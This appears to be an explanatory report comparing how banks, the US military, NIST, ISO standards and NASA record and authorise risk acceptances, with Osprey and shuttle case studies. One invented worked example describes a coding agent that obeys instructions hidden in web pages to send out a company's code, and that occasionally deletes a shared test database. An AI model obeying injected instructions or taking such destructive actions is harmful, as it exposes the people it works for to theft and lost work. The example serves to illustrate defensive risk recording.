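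The PRA expects whoever approves a model, in this case the committee, to make sure that the validators' recommendations are carried out. The bank records the model in its inventory, a register of all its models, with the limits on its use, the validators' findings, the repairs still to be made and the dates of past and future checks. The validators might review this model every year and a minor one every three years. If the developers change the method substantially, the model goes through validation and approval again.

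Unemployment could also rise to 9% six months after the approval. The model would then be outside its operating boundaries, even though nobody had changed its code. The bank would have to decide whether to keep using it with a larger adjustment or switch to something else.

### What makes a challenge effective

In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, defined "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective, informed people, such as validators, who can find a model's limitations and get them dealt with. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence. A validator who is right may still lack influence if the head of mortgages is too senior to contradict.

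Influence is the hardest of these to judge from outside. The 2011 guidance suggested looking for cases in which the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. This seems a better test than an organisation chart. If validators have examined 200 models and never caused a change, either the developers are extraordinarily good or the bank is ignoring the validators. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve kept the idea of effective challenge and asked for expertise, independence and standing in the organisation, but it dropped the suggestion to look for such changes.

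The people who use a model also challenge it, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that users are less likely to question a result that gives them an advantage. A trading desk, for example, has little reason to complain about a model that makes its positions look safe.

JPMorgan lost more than $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Bruno Iksil, a trader nicknamed the London Whale, had built up the positions. According to the news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), the bank's adoption of a formula that understated risks "fueled" the loss. The formula measured value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a given period. JPMorgan returned to its earlier formula in May 2012, and by April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model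 for these positions since January 2012.

That pace was unusual. A former JPMorgan risk manager quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) said such updates normally happened no more than once a year. Lesley Daniels Webster, a former head of market risk at the bank, described a formal approval process in which staff usually ran the new model beside the old one for about three months. Daniels Webster retired in 2005, so her account is weak evidence of how JPMorgan approved the 2012 formula. But it suggests formal approval was an established practice at the bank, which still adopted a formula that understated its risk.

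Neither the 2011 guidance nor SS1/23 gives validators a veto. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to more senior people. They gave the power to restrict a model to "control staff", a broader group that managed the validation process and monitored limits on use. In SS1/23, the PRA expects validators to have access to the board or its committees when they are worried about a model. A committee can therefore hear a validator's objection and still approve the model.

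A military user representative has more power than bank validators to block an acceptance, because a High or Serious risk can't be accepted if the representative refuses to concur. But the representative mainly considers whether the users should run the risk, while bank validators test the estimate itself. In the mortgage example, the validators found 1.8% where the developers had 1%, and a user representative would be unlikely to find that by reading the developers' report.

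### Approvals that are meant to expire

Sometimes a bank has to use a model before validating it. For example, it might buy a smaller lender on the 10th of the month and have to value that lender's loans by the 30th, when a proper validation takes three months. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, the bank may do this, but it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance no longer requires such exceptions to be temporary.

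The PRA defines exceptions more broadly. Its definition includes using a model that the bank hasn't approved or validated, using a model outside its intended purpose, and continuing to use a model that persistently misses its performance targets or whose predictions don't match actual outcomes. For material models, the bank should decide in advance which exceptions it would allow. An exception to the rules on use should be temporary, include an adjustment to the model's results, and have senior management's support.

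In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to list exceptions in the model inventory, along with how long they expected each model to remain valid. They also suggested timelines for finishing the validation. The PRA similarly wants the inventory to track whether the bank has fixed serious deficiencies.

None of the three texts sets a maximum length for an exception or specifies whether the bank must stop using the model when the exception expires. A bank that renews a three-month exception twelve times will have used an unvalidated model for more than three years, even though each renewal may have looked reasonable. The PRA expects banks to set triggers so that prolonged use of an adjustment leads to a new validation and repairs, but it sets no similar limit on renewing exceptions.

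An expiry date also has little effect if the bank has no alternative model. The bank can't switch off the model that calculates its capital, so the committee will probably extend the approval on the last day. Running the old model in parallel is expensive, but it lets the committee go back to that model if it rejects an extension.

### Does a more important model need a more senior approver?

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance does not specify the approver's rank. It advises banks to make clear who is responsible for each key activity and lets them decide how to organise those responsibilities. The 2011 guidance mentioned rank only as one possible sign that the person validators reported to had enough influence.

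The PRA does not require the approver's seniority to rise with the model's tier, but three of its expectations come closer to that. Firms should document how senior someone must be to perform each role effectively. The board should question the results of the most material models and understand what would happen if those models performed badly. Adjustments to material models should go to "the appropriate level of authority", with senior management and the risk or audit committee as examples.

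A UK bank could meet the PRA's expectations either by sending every model to a single committee or by choosing the approver according to the model's tier. Under the second arrangement, top-tier models could go to a committee under the chief risk officer, middle-tier models to the head of model risk, and the rest to a manager two levels down. A single committee might have little time for the important models. Tiered approval would give model owners a stronger motive to argue for a low tier rating, because the rating would determine who signs.

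The PRA also expects the board to set a model risk appetite, which states how much model risk the firm will accept and of what kinds, and includes thresholds for performance and tolerance for errors. This is an acceptance criterion, in the terms used for the saw. The directors set the limits beforehand, and a committee applies them to each model.

Bank tiers reflect how much depends on a model, whereas the risk levels in MIL-STD-882E also reflect how likely harm is. In the military scheme, a lower probability estimate can therefore pass the decision to a less senior person. The mortgage model stays in the top tier however well it performs, because £20 billion still depends on it, so its developers can't get a less senior approver by claiming that an error is unlikely. A model can also move up a tier if it is hard to understand.

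A model's tier reveals little about its residual risk. A top-tier model with 30 years of good data may be less likely to cause a loss than a middle-tier model the bank built last month. If a bank used the tier alone to choose the approver, its most senior people would spend their time on the well-tested model.

A bank can also split a model to lower its tier, as a military programme can split a hazard. Four regional mortgage models covering £5 billion each might all fall below the top tier. Validators must reassess each model's tier, which gives some protection against this. US and UK regulators also want banks to consider model risk in aggregate, including the risk that several models share the same data or assumptions. The bank guidance is better than the military standard on this point.

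In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". An executive committee is therefore a more natural authority for accepting this risk than for accepting the risk of a fighter's oxygen valve, because the executives' own bank will pay for most of their mistakes. This reasoning is weaker when a bad model prevents a family from getting a mortgage. Neither the US guidance nor SS1/23 requires a borrowers' representative to agree before a bank uses a model.

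## What should a written risk acceptance contain?

A good record shows someone who took no part in the decision what risk the organisation took, what evidence it relied on, who agreed to the risk and when that agreement ends. No single standard covers everything such a reader would need. The US military standard is the most thorough about the hazard, US federal rules on computer security are better on conditions and expiry, and the international standard for medical devices is the only one of the three that covers benefits.

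### Which fields are compulsory?

When a contract cites MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense requires a hazard tracking system, a database with an entry for each known hazard. Each entry must cover the hazard, the accidents it could cause, the safeguards engineers considered, the ones they chose, proof that these work, and any risk acceptances. The government also keeps a description of the accepted configuration for the life of the system.

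Each entry gives the initial risk, which is the first assessment of the hazard; the target risk, which is the level the Program Manager plans to reach; and the event risk, which is what remains on the day people are exposed. If a record confused the event risk with the target risk, a manager could sign because of a safeguard that isn't in place yet. According to an NDIA briefing, the 2012 edition dropped the term "residual risk" because the department's policy specifies when someone must accept a risk.

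The basic standard does not require the entry to name the signatory or give a date. Those fields belong to Task 106, a part of the standard that applies only if the contract includes it. Task 106 adds the hardware or software version, the cause of the hazard, the title and organisation of whoever accepted the risk or concurred, the date, the location of the signed document, and a log of every change to the entry. Even Task 106 has no field for an expiry date, a claimed benefit or dissent.

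US federal agencies need a current authorisation to operate a computer system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the process in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37), and published the current edition in December 2018. NIST's *RMF Quick Start Guide Authorize Step Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) explains that the White House budget office requires agencies to use the framework. NIST (2026) still referred readers to the framework in June 2026, when it released new guidance on system plans.

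The system's owner compiles a package of security plans, assessors' reports and a list of repairs still to make. A senior authorising official studies it, consults the agency's risk executive and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The official can delegate the preparation but not the acceptance. The system's owner can't be its authorising official, because NIST regards that as a potential conflict of interest. The written decision includes any limits on use, an expiry date or a review schedule, and any events that would trigger a review.

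To claim conformity with ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard, a company must follow ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). It must set acceptance criteria, name an owner for each risk, estimate each risk's likelihood and consequences, compare its safeguards with a standard list and justify leaving any out. It must then get the risk owners' "acceptance of the residual information security risks", according to the clause as quoted in *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*, a guide by the consultancy High Table. ISO 31000 leaves open whether a risk owner may accept a risk, but ISO/IEC 27001 requires the owner to be the one who accepts it. Unlike NIST's rules, the clause does not bar the system's owner from signing.

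Under ISO 14971, the medical device standard last revised in 2019, a manufacturer may weigh a risk that fails its own criteria against the benefits of the intended use if further safeguards are not practicable. It does this by reviewing data and literature, and it must keep the analysis in the device's risk management file. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or narrows its use. A heart implant with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a serious infection, for example, might fail the criteria but still be justified for patients who would probably die without it.

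The table gives the closest requirement for each field of a full record.

| Field | Closest requirement |
|---|---|
| Version and conditions of use | MIL-STD-882E requires the configuration, and Task 106 the exact version |
| Hazard scenario | Compulsory in MIL-STD-882E |
| Risk before and after safeguards | Compulsory in MIL-STD-882E |
| Evidence | Compulsory in MIL-STD-882E (proof that safeguards work) and SP 800-37 (assessors' reports) |
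| Uncertainty and dissent | No dedicated field in any of the four, though ISO 31000 recommends that analysts document both |
| Options rejected, with reasons | ISO/IEC 27001 requires reasons for omitting safeguards on its list; MIL-STD-882E requires the options but not the reasons |
| Benefit claimed | ISO 14971, if the manufacturer relies on benefits to justify a risk that fails its criteria |
| Conditions | SP 800-37 |
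| Concurrence | MIL-STD-882E requires it for High and Serious risks, but only Task 106 records who gave it |
| Signatory | The authorising official in SP 800-37, the risk owner in ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Date of acceptance | Task 106 |
| Expiry | SP 800-37, as a date or a review schedule |
| Events that reopen the decision | SP 800-37, if the official names any |

The record is more useful if it cites the policy or letter that gave the signatory authority to accept the risk. Without that reference, a reader can't tell whether the signatory was entitled to sign.

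### A record for a coding agent

Suppose a parcel company wants its 60 developers to use an AI coding agent. The agent reads a task, looks up documentation on the web, changes the company's code and runs tests, and a developer reviews the result. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent follows it as if a developer had typed it. The instruction might be to send the company's code to the attacker.

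William Thacker (2012), then at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, recommended in a briefing on hazard tracking that engineers describe a hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome. On a table saw, the source is the spinning blade, the mechanism is a hand slipping past the guard, and the outcome is a lost finger. The parcel company's record, whose details are all invented, follows the same pattern.

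| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent release 4.1, settings file 17, automatic updates off |
| Conditions of use | 60 developers, at most 500 tasks a week, no access to payment code or customer data |
| Hazard | Theft of source code (outcome) when the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page (mechanism), because it can read our code and send data out (source) |
| Risk before safeguards | The agent tried to send code out in 60 of 400 staged attacks (15%). We expect 10 real attacks in 12 weeks, so 1.5 thefts. |
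| Safeguards | The agent can reach only 30 approved sites, and a filter blocks outgoing messages that contain our code |
| Risk after safeguards | Code got out in 2 of 400 staged attacks (0.5%), so we expect 0.05 thefts in 12 weeks. A theft would still cost about £400,000. |
| Evidence and uncertainty | Test report of 20 November 2026. The 95% range for the success rate is 0.06% to 1.8%. The 10 attacks are a guess, and there could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Nobody tested attacks spread over several pages. |
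| Options rejected | No web access: the agent failed 40% of trial tasks. Approved list without the public code-sharing site: it failed 25%. |
| Benefit claimed | 18 minutes saved per task in a four-week trial, or 150 hours a week |
| Conditions | Security staff check the filter's log every working day |
| Dissent | P. Lowe, head of security testing, expects nearer 50 attacks because anyone can post on the code-sharing site, and wants it off the list. R. Bell's answer: a quarter of tasks need the site, and a fourth blocked message will reopen the decision. |
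| Concurrence | L. Shaw, head of delivery systems, whose code is at risk |
| Accepted by | R. Bell, chief technology officer, under section 4 of the board's risk policy (single losses up to £500,000) |
| Date and expiry | 7 December 2026 to 1 March 2027. The agent's access ends on that date unless someone signs again. |
| Reopens if | The release, settings or approved sites change; the filter blocks a fourth message outside tests; any code gets out; or R. Bell leaves the post |

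The company values a developer's hour at £60, so the agent would save it £108,000 over the 12 weeks. This is more than the expected loss of £20,000, from 0.05 thefts at £400,000 each. But with 50 attacks and a success rate of 1.8%, the company should expect 0.9 thefts and a loss of £360,000. Someone reading a record that gave only the 0.5% would not see that the expected loss could exceed the saving.

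The uncertain figures also show what to find out next. Another 4,000 staged attacks would pin down the success rate but would not help estimate how many real attackers there are. The filter's log might, so the conditions focus on it.

The company that bought the agent still has to decide whether to accept the risk, even though the supplier has presumably judged the agent safe enough to sell. When one federal agency uses a system that another has authorised, NIST has an official of the agency using it review the original authorisation package and issue a separate "authorization to use". That official considers how old the evidence is and whether the new setting differs from the original one, can ask for more safeguards or add some, and carries the same responsibility as the official who first authorised the system. The parcel company could review the supplier's test results in much the same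 way, as they may provide little evidence about its own code or its 30 approved sites.

### "Risk is low, approved"

The same agent sometimes deletes the database that developers share for testing. Here are two ways to record the company's decision to live with that for now:

| Weak entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Agent might delete test data. Risk is low, approved. | Release 4.1 deleted the shared test database in 2 of 1,000 trial tasks. At 500 tasks a week, we expect one deletion a week. Each holds up about 15 developers for 40 minutes. Separate databases, due in February, should end the problem. T. Marsh, head of developer tools, accepts the risk until then under the chief technology officer's letter of 1 October 2026. Expires 1 March 2027. Reopens with any new release, or after five deletions in one week. |

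"Low" could mean that deletions are rare or that they do little damage. Here they are fairly common and waste about ten hours of work a week, out of the 150 hours the agent saves. A manager might well accept that, but someone who read "low" as "rare" would have agreed to a different risk. The adequate entry also keeps the February target apart from the present risk, so nobody can sign on the assumption that the separate databases already exist.

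The weak entry also omits the version, so the old approval would still appear to cover release 4.2 even if that release deleted the database ten times as often.

Neither entry is long. A small risk doesn't need 15 fields, but it does need a number or a plain description, a name and an end date. An organisation that demands the full form for every risk will probably get a lot of copied text.

### When does an acceptance end?

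Bank regulators do not specify what happens when an exception expires, but NIST says a federal computer system needs a valid authorisation both to start operating and to continue. If the authorising official finds the risk unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the agency halts all activity on the system.

The official sets the expiry date and can bring it forward if concerns increase. NIST also lets the official authorise a short live test before every safeguard is in place, with limits such as fewer users or extra logging. The official can withdraw an authorisation if the owner breaks its conditions, and failing to keep up the monitoring may be sufficient grounds.

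Agencies can replace the expiry date with "ongoing authorization", under which the official reviews new monitoring data on a schedule and confirms each time that the risk is still acceptable. The system must first pass a full review from scratch, and the agency needs a working monitoring programme. Each agency decides how formal the confirmation is, so it could in principle be a single click. Ongoing authorization suits a system that changes every week, but a fixed date is safer where the monitoring is new or patchy, as it would be at the parcel company.

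A change of authorising official also triggers a review. The new official examines the package and signs it, which formally transfers responsibility. An official who is unhappy with the risk can start a new authorisation or continue the existing one under new conditions, but may not extend its original expiry date. The parcel company's record has the same kind of trigger because R. Bell's successor has not accepted the risk.

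Triggers based on change are easier to evade than dates. NIST defines a significant change to a system as one likely to substantively affect security or privacy, so somebody has to judge whether, for example, a new operating system counts. Walter Houser, commenting on a draft of the previous edition in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), wrote that many agencies treated no change as significant, largely to avoid authorising the system again, and that some might put off useful upgrades for the same reason. This is one reviewer's impression from 2009, but the incentive is plausible.

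For an AI agent, it is better to name the change that reopens an acceptance, such as any new release, than to rely on the word "significant". But some suppliers update their models often, and a company that reopened every acceptance each time would soon stop reading them. It could instead rerun the 400 staged attacks on each new release and let the acceptance stand if code gets out in no more than four. The company would have to write that limit into the record before anyone saw the results.

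### Many small acceptances

Suppose the company has 12 open acceptances for the agent, and each covers a 5% chance of a serious loss by March. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A director who would accept a 5% risk might refuse a 46% risk, but none of the 12 records shows the combined figure.

The risks may also be linked. If all 12 depend on the same filter, one fault in it could cause several losses at once. In the extreme case, the chance of any loss falls back to 5%, but all 12 losses would happen together. The expected number of losses is 0.6 either way, so that total alone would not show whether the risks are linked.

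The company therefore needs one more record for the agent as a whole. It should list the open acceptances and their expiry dates, state the combined risk, name any safeguard that several of them share, and be signed by someone entitled to accept the total. If R. Bell may accept single losses up to £500,000 and a failed filter could cost £3 million, the board should sign the overall record. Somebody should update it whenever an acceptance opens or closes.

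ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer, once safeguards are in place, to judge the overall residual risk against the benefits of the device, using a method and criteria set out in its risk management plan. The manufacturer must also tell users about significant risks that remain. NIST partly addresses overall risk by having the official authorise a whole system rather than one hazard at a time. Where an agency head has delegated these decisions, officials report them upwards so that someone can see the risk across the agency. For AI models, Anthropic's Risk Reports and the Model Report required under the EU's code of practice also cover many dangers in one document.

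### What can an auditor check from the record alone?

An auditor who has only the coding agent's record can check the arithmetic (0.5% of 10 attacks is 0.05) and confirm that the tests came before the signature and that the £400,000 loss is within R. Bell's stated limit. If today is 15 March 2027 and there is no newer signature, the acceptance has lapsed. Gaps such as a safeguard without a test or a dissent without an answer are also informative.

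The change log that Task 106 requires would also let an auditor check why a risk estimate changed. Suppose someone lowered the estimate for the fighter's oxygen valve a week before signing, so that the Program Manager could sign instead of an executive. The log would show the change, and the auditor could look for the new valve or new data that justified it. A record with only the final figure would hide the change. NIST also preserves earlier evidence by having assessors add retest results to their report without altering the original findings.

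The auditor could also use access to the company's systems to check whether release 4.1 is in use and whether anyone reads the filter's log. It is much harder to establish whether the staged attacks resembled real ones, or whether R. Bell understood the range of 1 to 50.

### Is this just paperwork?

Safety professionals worry as much as outsiders do about documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call "paper safety" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They are writing about safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. A risk acceptance would often rest on a safety case. They argue that current safety cases for frontier AI risk becoming paper safety because developers mostly write them around the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engine makers, by contrast, rely on choices made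 throughout the design, and testing is only one part of their case.

Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who objects to safety cases for frontier AI altogether and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from early development until the system is retired. An acceptance record written on the day of release would have the same weakness as the documents they criticise. It would be better to open the entry when someone first identifies the hazard, as military programmes do, and add the signature later.

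If a company keeps risk acceptance records mainly to show a court that it followed a process, its lawyers may prefer vague wording, because "risk is low" is harder to prove wrong than "0.05 thefts in 12 weeks".

The parcel company's record is harder to use in this way because it can turn out to be wrong within three months. With safeguards on, the filter stopped the agent's message in 58 of the 400 staged attacks, or 14.5%. If there are 10 real attacks by March, as R. Bell estimates, the filter should block one or two messages. If there are 50, as P. Lowe estimates, it should block about seven. Assuming attacks arrive at random, the chance of at least four blocked messages is about 6% under R. Bell's estimate and about 93% under P. Lowe's. Somebody has to check the count when the acceptance expires, and the recorded dissent gives them an estimate to compare it with.

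This works less well for rare disasters, because an uneventful 12 weeks is almost no evidence about them. The record can then contain testable claims only about the safeguards, such as how often the filter fails in a drill.

People may also stop recording dissent. An engineer who expects a written objection to come up in court or at the next pay review may raise it only in conversation. A company can make objecting more normal by asking every reviewer, including those who agree with the decision, to write down the strongest reason against signing. An auditor who then found 200 acceptances without a single objection would have good reason to ask how the company filled in the objections field.

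## Do signed acceptances and authority tiers work in practice?

Accidents have happened both when people skipped formal acceptance and when they completed it. On the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft, engineers repeatedly rated a gear defect as Serious, but nobody appears to have obtained the required acceptance until after a fatal crash. NASA managers relied on bad estimates when they formally accepted the faults that later destroyed two space shuttles. Researchers have studied whether people make better decisions when they must answer for them, but there is little evidence on whether a more senior signatory helps.

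### A Serious risk that nobody processed

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like a plane. Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages it for the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy through a Joint Program Office. Each rotor has its own gearbox, and if one stops driving its rotor in flight, the Osprey can roll over and crash.

Many of the gears are made of a steel alloy called X-53, in which tiny impurities called inclusions can start a crack. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service that reviewed the unpublished risk assessments, NAVAIR and the manufacturer, Bell Boeing, had known about the inclusions since 2011. The first in-flight gear failure that engineers attributed to an inclusion happened in 2013. Bell's engineers formally assessed the risk in 2014, 2020 and 2022. The programme's safety chief later confirmed that the 2014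 and 2020 assessments both rated the risk Catastrophic in severity and Remote in probability, a combination that makes a risk Serious. For the Osprey, Remote means at least one event per million flight hours.

Under the department's tiers, an official at Program Executive Officer level must accept a Serious risk, with the users' concurrence, before anyone flies. On 29 November 2023 a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey near the Japanese island of Yakushima, and all eight people on board died. An investigator asked the safety chief whether anyone had completed acceptances with the Air Force for the 2014 and 2020 risks. The chief replied, "Those risks were not processed," and knew of no completed acceptances.

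The programme office formally accepted the inclusion risk in March 2024, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). The Osprey fleet returned to service that month after a three-month grounding.

The missing step affected the crew. Magnetic detectors in the gearbox oil catch bits of metal, and the cockpit displays an advisory each time a detector burns one off. The crew got their first advisory 49 minutes before the crash. They got their third about 13 minutes after the first, when they were some ten miles from a suitable airfield. Air Force guidance then called for landing "as soon as practical" but let the pilot decide. The pilot continued towards Okinawa, almost 300 nautical miles away over open water. The pilot remembered an earlier flight on which about a hundred such advisories in 15 minutes had turned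 out to involve one sliver of metal.

The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* concluded that the pilot's decisions were a cause of the crash. It also found that the programme had given its safety assessments "insufficient treatment" and had not adequately shared them with the services, which limited the services' chances to add their own restrictions. *Deadly Delay*, an analysis by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, accuses the board of judging the crew with hindsight. The criticism seems fair, since the crew did not know what the programme office knew about the gears.

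Conley's board could not determine what started the crack because later damage had hidden the evidence. According to Aerossurance, an internal safety board thought an inclusion was the most likely cause.

### How good was the estimate?

Anyone who signed in 2014 would have relied on a weak estimate, which assumed a safeguard that the programme had not put in place. Bell's engineers worked out how often inclusions crack gears and multiplied that by the chance that a crack would bring the aircraft down before the pilot could land. They set that chance at 50%, assuming that half of all failures would shed detectable chips and that the pilot would then land safely. But the flight manual did not require pilots to react immediately to the first or second advisory.

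The engineers also wrongly assumed that if one of the five high-speed pinion gears in each gearbox cracked, the others would carry the load. Ground tests after the crash showed that a cracked high-speed pinion could destroy the gearbox in as little as five minutes. Aerossurance reports that the internal safety board found the 2014 assessment had not adequately covered this gear and had no supporting test data.

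The results depended heavily on the engineers' assumptions. In 2020 they assumed that Navy Ospreys would spend 80% of their time over water with nowhere to land, and estimated nearly eight catastrophic failures per million flight hours for the Navy. The 2022 assessment, of a related flaw in the same steel, used 40% and rated the risk as Medium. A Program Manager could have accepted a Medium risk without the users' formal agreement.

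An executive's signature in 2014 probably would not have saved the crew by itself. Bell had no concrete way to remove the inclusions, and an executive who saw a figure of around one in a million might well have accepted the risk.

The users' concurrence could have made more difference, because somebody would have had to show the assessment to the Air Force. After the crash, the Air Force told crews to land as soon as practical at the first advisory and as soon as possible at the second, and to stay within 30 minutes of a landing site. It could have done this nine years earlier, without a new gear, if it had known about the assessment and taken it seriously.

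### Many open risks, for many years

On 12 December 2025, NAVAIR and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released reports on the Osprey. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) and NAVAIR's review each give a total of 28 unresolved risks, but the two totals don't appear to cover the same risks.

| | GAO, as of June 2025 | NAVAIR review |
|---|---|---|
| Risks counted | Unresolved, excluding six general ones such as bird strikes | Unresolved and potentially catastrophic |
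| Total | 28 | 28 |
| Serious | 8 | 12 |
| Medium | 18 | 16 |
| Age | Median of about 9 years | Average of more than 10 years |

The split in GAO's column comes from Air Force Times (2025) and does not account for two of the risks. The eight Serious risks had been open for a median of ten years. NAVAIR's figures come from The Air Current and from Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). On average, the Osprey's unresolved catastrophic risks were older than those of any other Navy aircraft.

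An unresolved risk may already have a signed acceptance, and NAVAIR's list includes some risks that somebody has accepted. *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), reports that the programme office had made 79 assessments since 2010. It had closed 45, meaning it had finished its safeguards and accepted the remaining risk. Of the other 34, 19 had no completed analysis or response, and the office was monitoring 15 for trends.

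NAVAIR found that the aircraft's cumulative risk had been growing since it entered service. A Catastrophic risk rated Remote should cause at least one catastrophic event per million flight hours, so 12 such risks should have caused at least about ten over the 840,000 hours the fleet had flown by February 2026. In fact, six of the 12 risks had led to 74 events in flight, of which three were catastrophic. Some of the estimates are therefore probably too high, or apply to only part of the flying. Even so, three in 840,000 hours is about 36 times the one per ten million hours that the military typically allows when it certifies an aircraft.

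NAVAIR enforces its airworthiness standards when it first certifies an aircraft, but the review found that it does not regularly check the accumulated risk afterward. Executives could have correctly signed for each of the 12 risks without anyone deciding whether the total was tolerable.

Earlier reviews of the Osprey in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations, and NAVAIR found that the recommendations had led to little change. Seven of the 12 most serious accidents in the four years before the latest review involved part failures, and those risks were already in the programme's database.

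The V-22's clutch is the clearest example. In a hard clutch engagement, the clutch between the engine and the gearbox slips and then grabs again, which can make the aircraft uncontrollable. The programme first saw this in 2010 and rated it Serious. It redesigned the clutch and updated its procedures, but did not fully understand the failure and had no effective safeguard until 2023. By then a crash in June 2022 had killed five Marines. The safeguard limits how many hours the part may fly before it is replaced. *V-22 Program Update*, NAVAIR's testimony to Congress (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026), reports that the fleet has flown more than 127,000 hours since then without another incident.

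Much of the delay was due to funding problems. Officials told GAO that funding priorities had shifted, that sponsors had not always agreed to pay for fixes, and that it was hard to align three services with fleets of very different sizes. This weakens the best argument for having senior officials sign for large risks, which is that they can pay for a safer design. Three services fund the Osprey, so an executive might be senior enough to sign for a risk but still unable to fix it.

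The acceptance process also left out many dangers. Moldafsky testified that of 242 causes reported for serious Osprey accidents, 138 were human error in operations and 73 were equipment failures. Units had complained about overworked maintenance staff and inexperienced crews, but the programme office treated these complaints as outside its process because each service manages its own people. Nobody formally analysed these risks, so they never received a rating that would have required a signature.

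Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, objects that GAO makes the Osprey look like an outlier, when its long-run accident record is near the middle of the US military fleet. But GAO found that the Air Force version had the highest rate of serious accidents among 37 aircraft types in five of nine years. Even if Laird is right about the record, the programme left two Serious ratings unprocessed.

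Dougherty and Walsh report that by February 2026 NAVAIR had closed 24 of the 32 recommendations from its review, and that the services had set up a forum of senior officers to oversee the aircraft. In July 2026 GAO still listed all five of its own recommendations as open.

### The same risk with signatures

The programme handled the gears differently after another failure. On 20 November 2024, an inclusion broke a different X-53 gear on an Air Force Osprey in New Mexico. Within 13 seconds the crew decided to land, and nobody was seriously hurt. Investigators partly credited the squadron's greater awareness of risk since the earlier crash, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage*. This is weak evidence that telling crews about a risk saves lives, because these pilots saw the oil pressure falling and an engine failing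 and would probably have landed anyway.

A new assessment followed within a month. The Air Current reported that NAVAIR shared this one with the operators, and that commanders from the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy signed acknowledgements. The assessment's upper estimate was 7.45 catastrophic failures per million flight hours. The fleet's record of one crash and two near misses in 800,000 hours works out to 3.75 per million. Purer steel should cut failures by 85%, but that would still leave about 1.1 per million hours at the upper estimate, so the engineers expected the risk to stay Serious "for the foreseeable future".

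If the fleet flies about 40,000 hours a year, the upper estimate means one catastrophic failure every three or four years. New restrictions on gearboxes with few flight hours should reduce this risk, because most inclusion failures happen early in a gear's life. Unlike the Air Force in 2014, the commanders had the estimate when they accepted the risk, and they may have been right to accept it for an aircraft that can do things no helicopter can.

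As with the oxygen valve, the authority tier depends on the unit of exposure. If exposure is counted over an aircraft's life of 8,000 hours, the upper estimate would make the risk High and move it up one more tier.

In September 2023, NAVAIR began asking for users' concurrence on Medium risks that could be catastrophic, as it already did for Serious and High risks. A lower probability estimate therefore no longer removes the users from the decision.

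### NASA's waivers

NASA managers signed waivers for the fault that later destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of its booster rockets. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 headquarters approved a waiver. In 1985, after hot gas had burned through a seal on one flight, the booster project imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until somebody had dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, the project's manager, waived the constraint for one flight after another. On 28 January 1986 a joint on Challenger leaked, and the crew of seven died.

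The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported in 1986 that the most senior shuttle managers had not known about the constraint or its waivers. The authority tiers were at fault because they allowed later waivers to be approved at project level, although headquarters had approved the first one and the evidence had since become worse.

The assessment was flawed too. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and a vice-president signed the recommendation to launch, so requiring a more senior signature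 made the decision worse in this case.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had knocked a hole in a wing during launch. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow for such strikes. But shuttles kept returning with minor damage, and NASA came to treat the foam as an accepted risk to be handled with repairs between flights. Managers took each safe landing as evidence that the next strike would be harmless, although it mostly showed that the foam had not hit anything vital.

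The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended in 2003 that an independent technical authority control waivers of technical requirements. Programme managers had been deciding on waivers while also being responsible for cost and schedule. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. The programme manager still accepts the residual risk, but the relevant technical authority must first concur on the technical merits. If the risk is to people, they or their official spokesperson must also formally consent. This goes further than the military rule, under which a command agrees on behalf of its crews.

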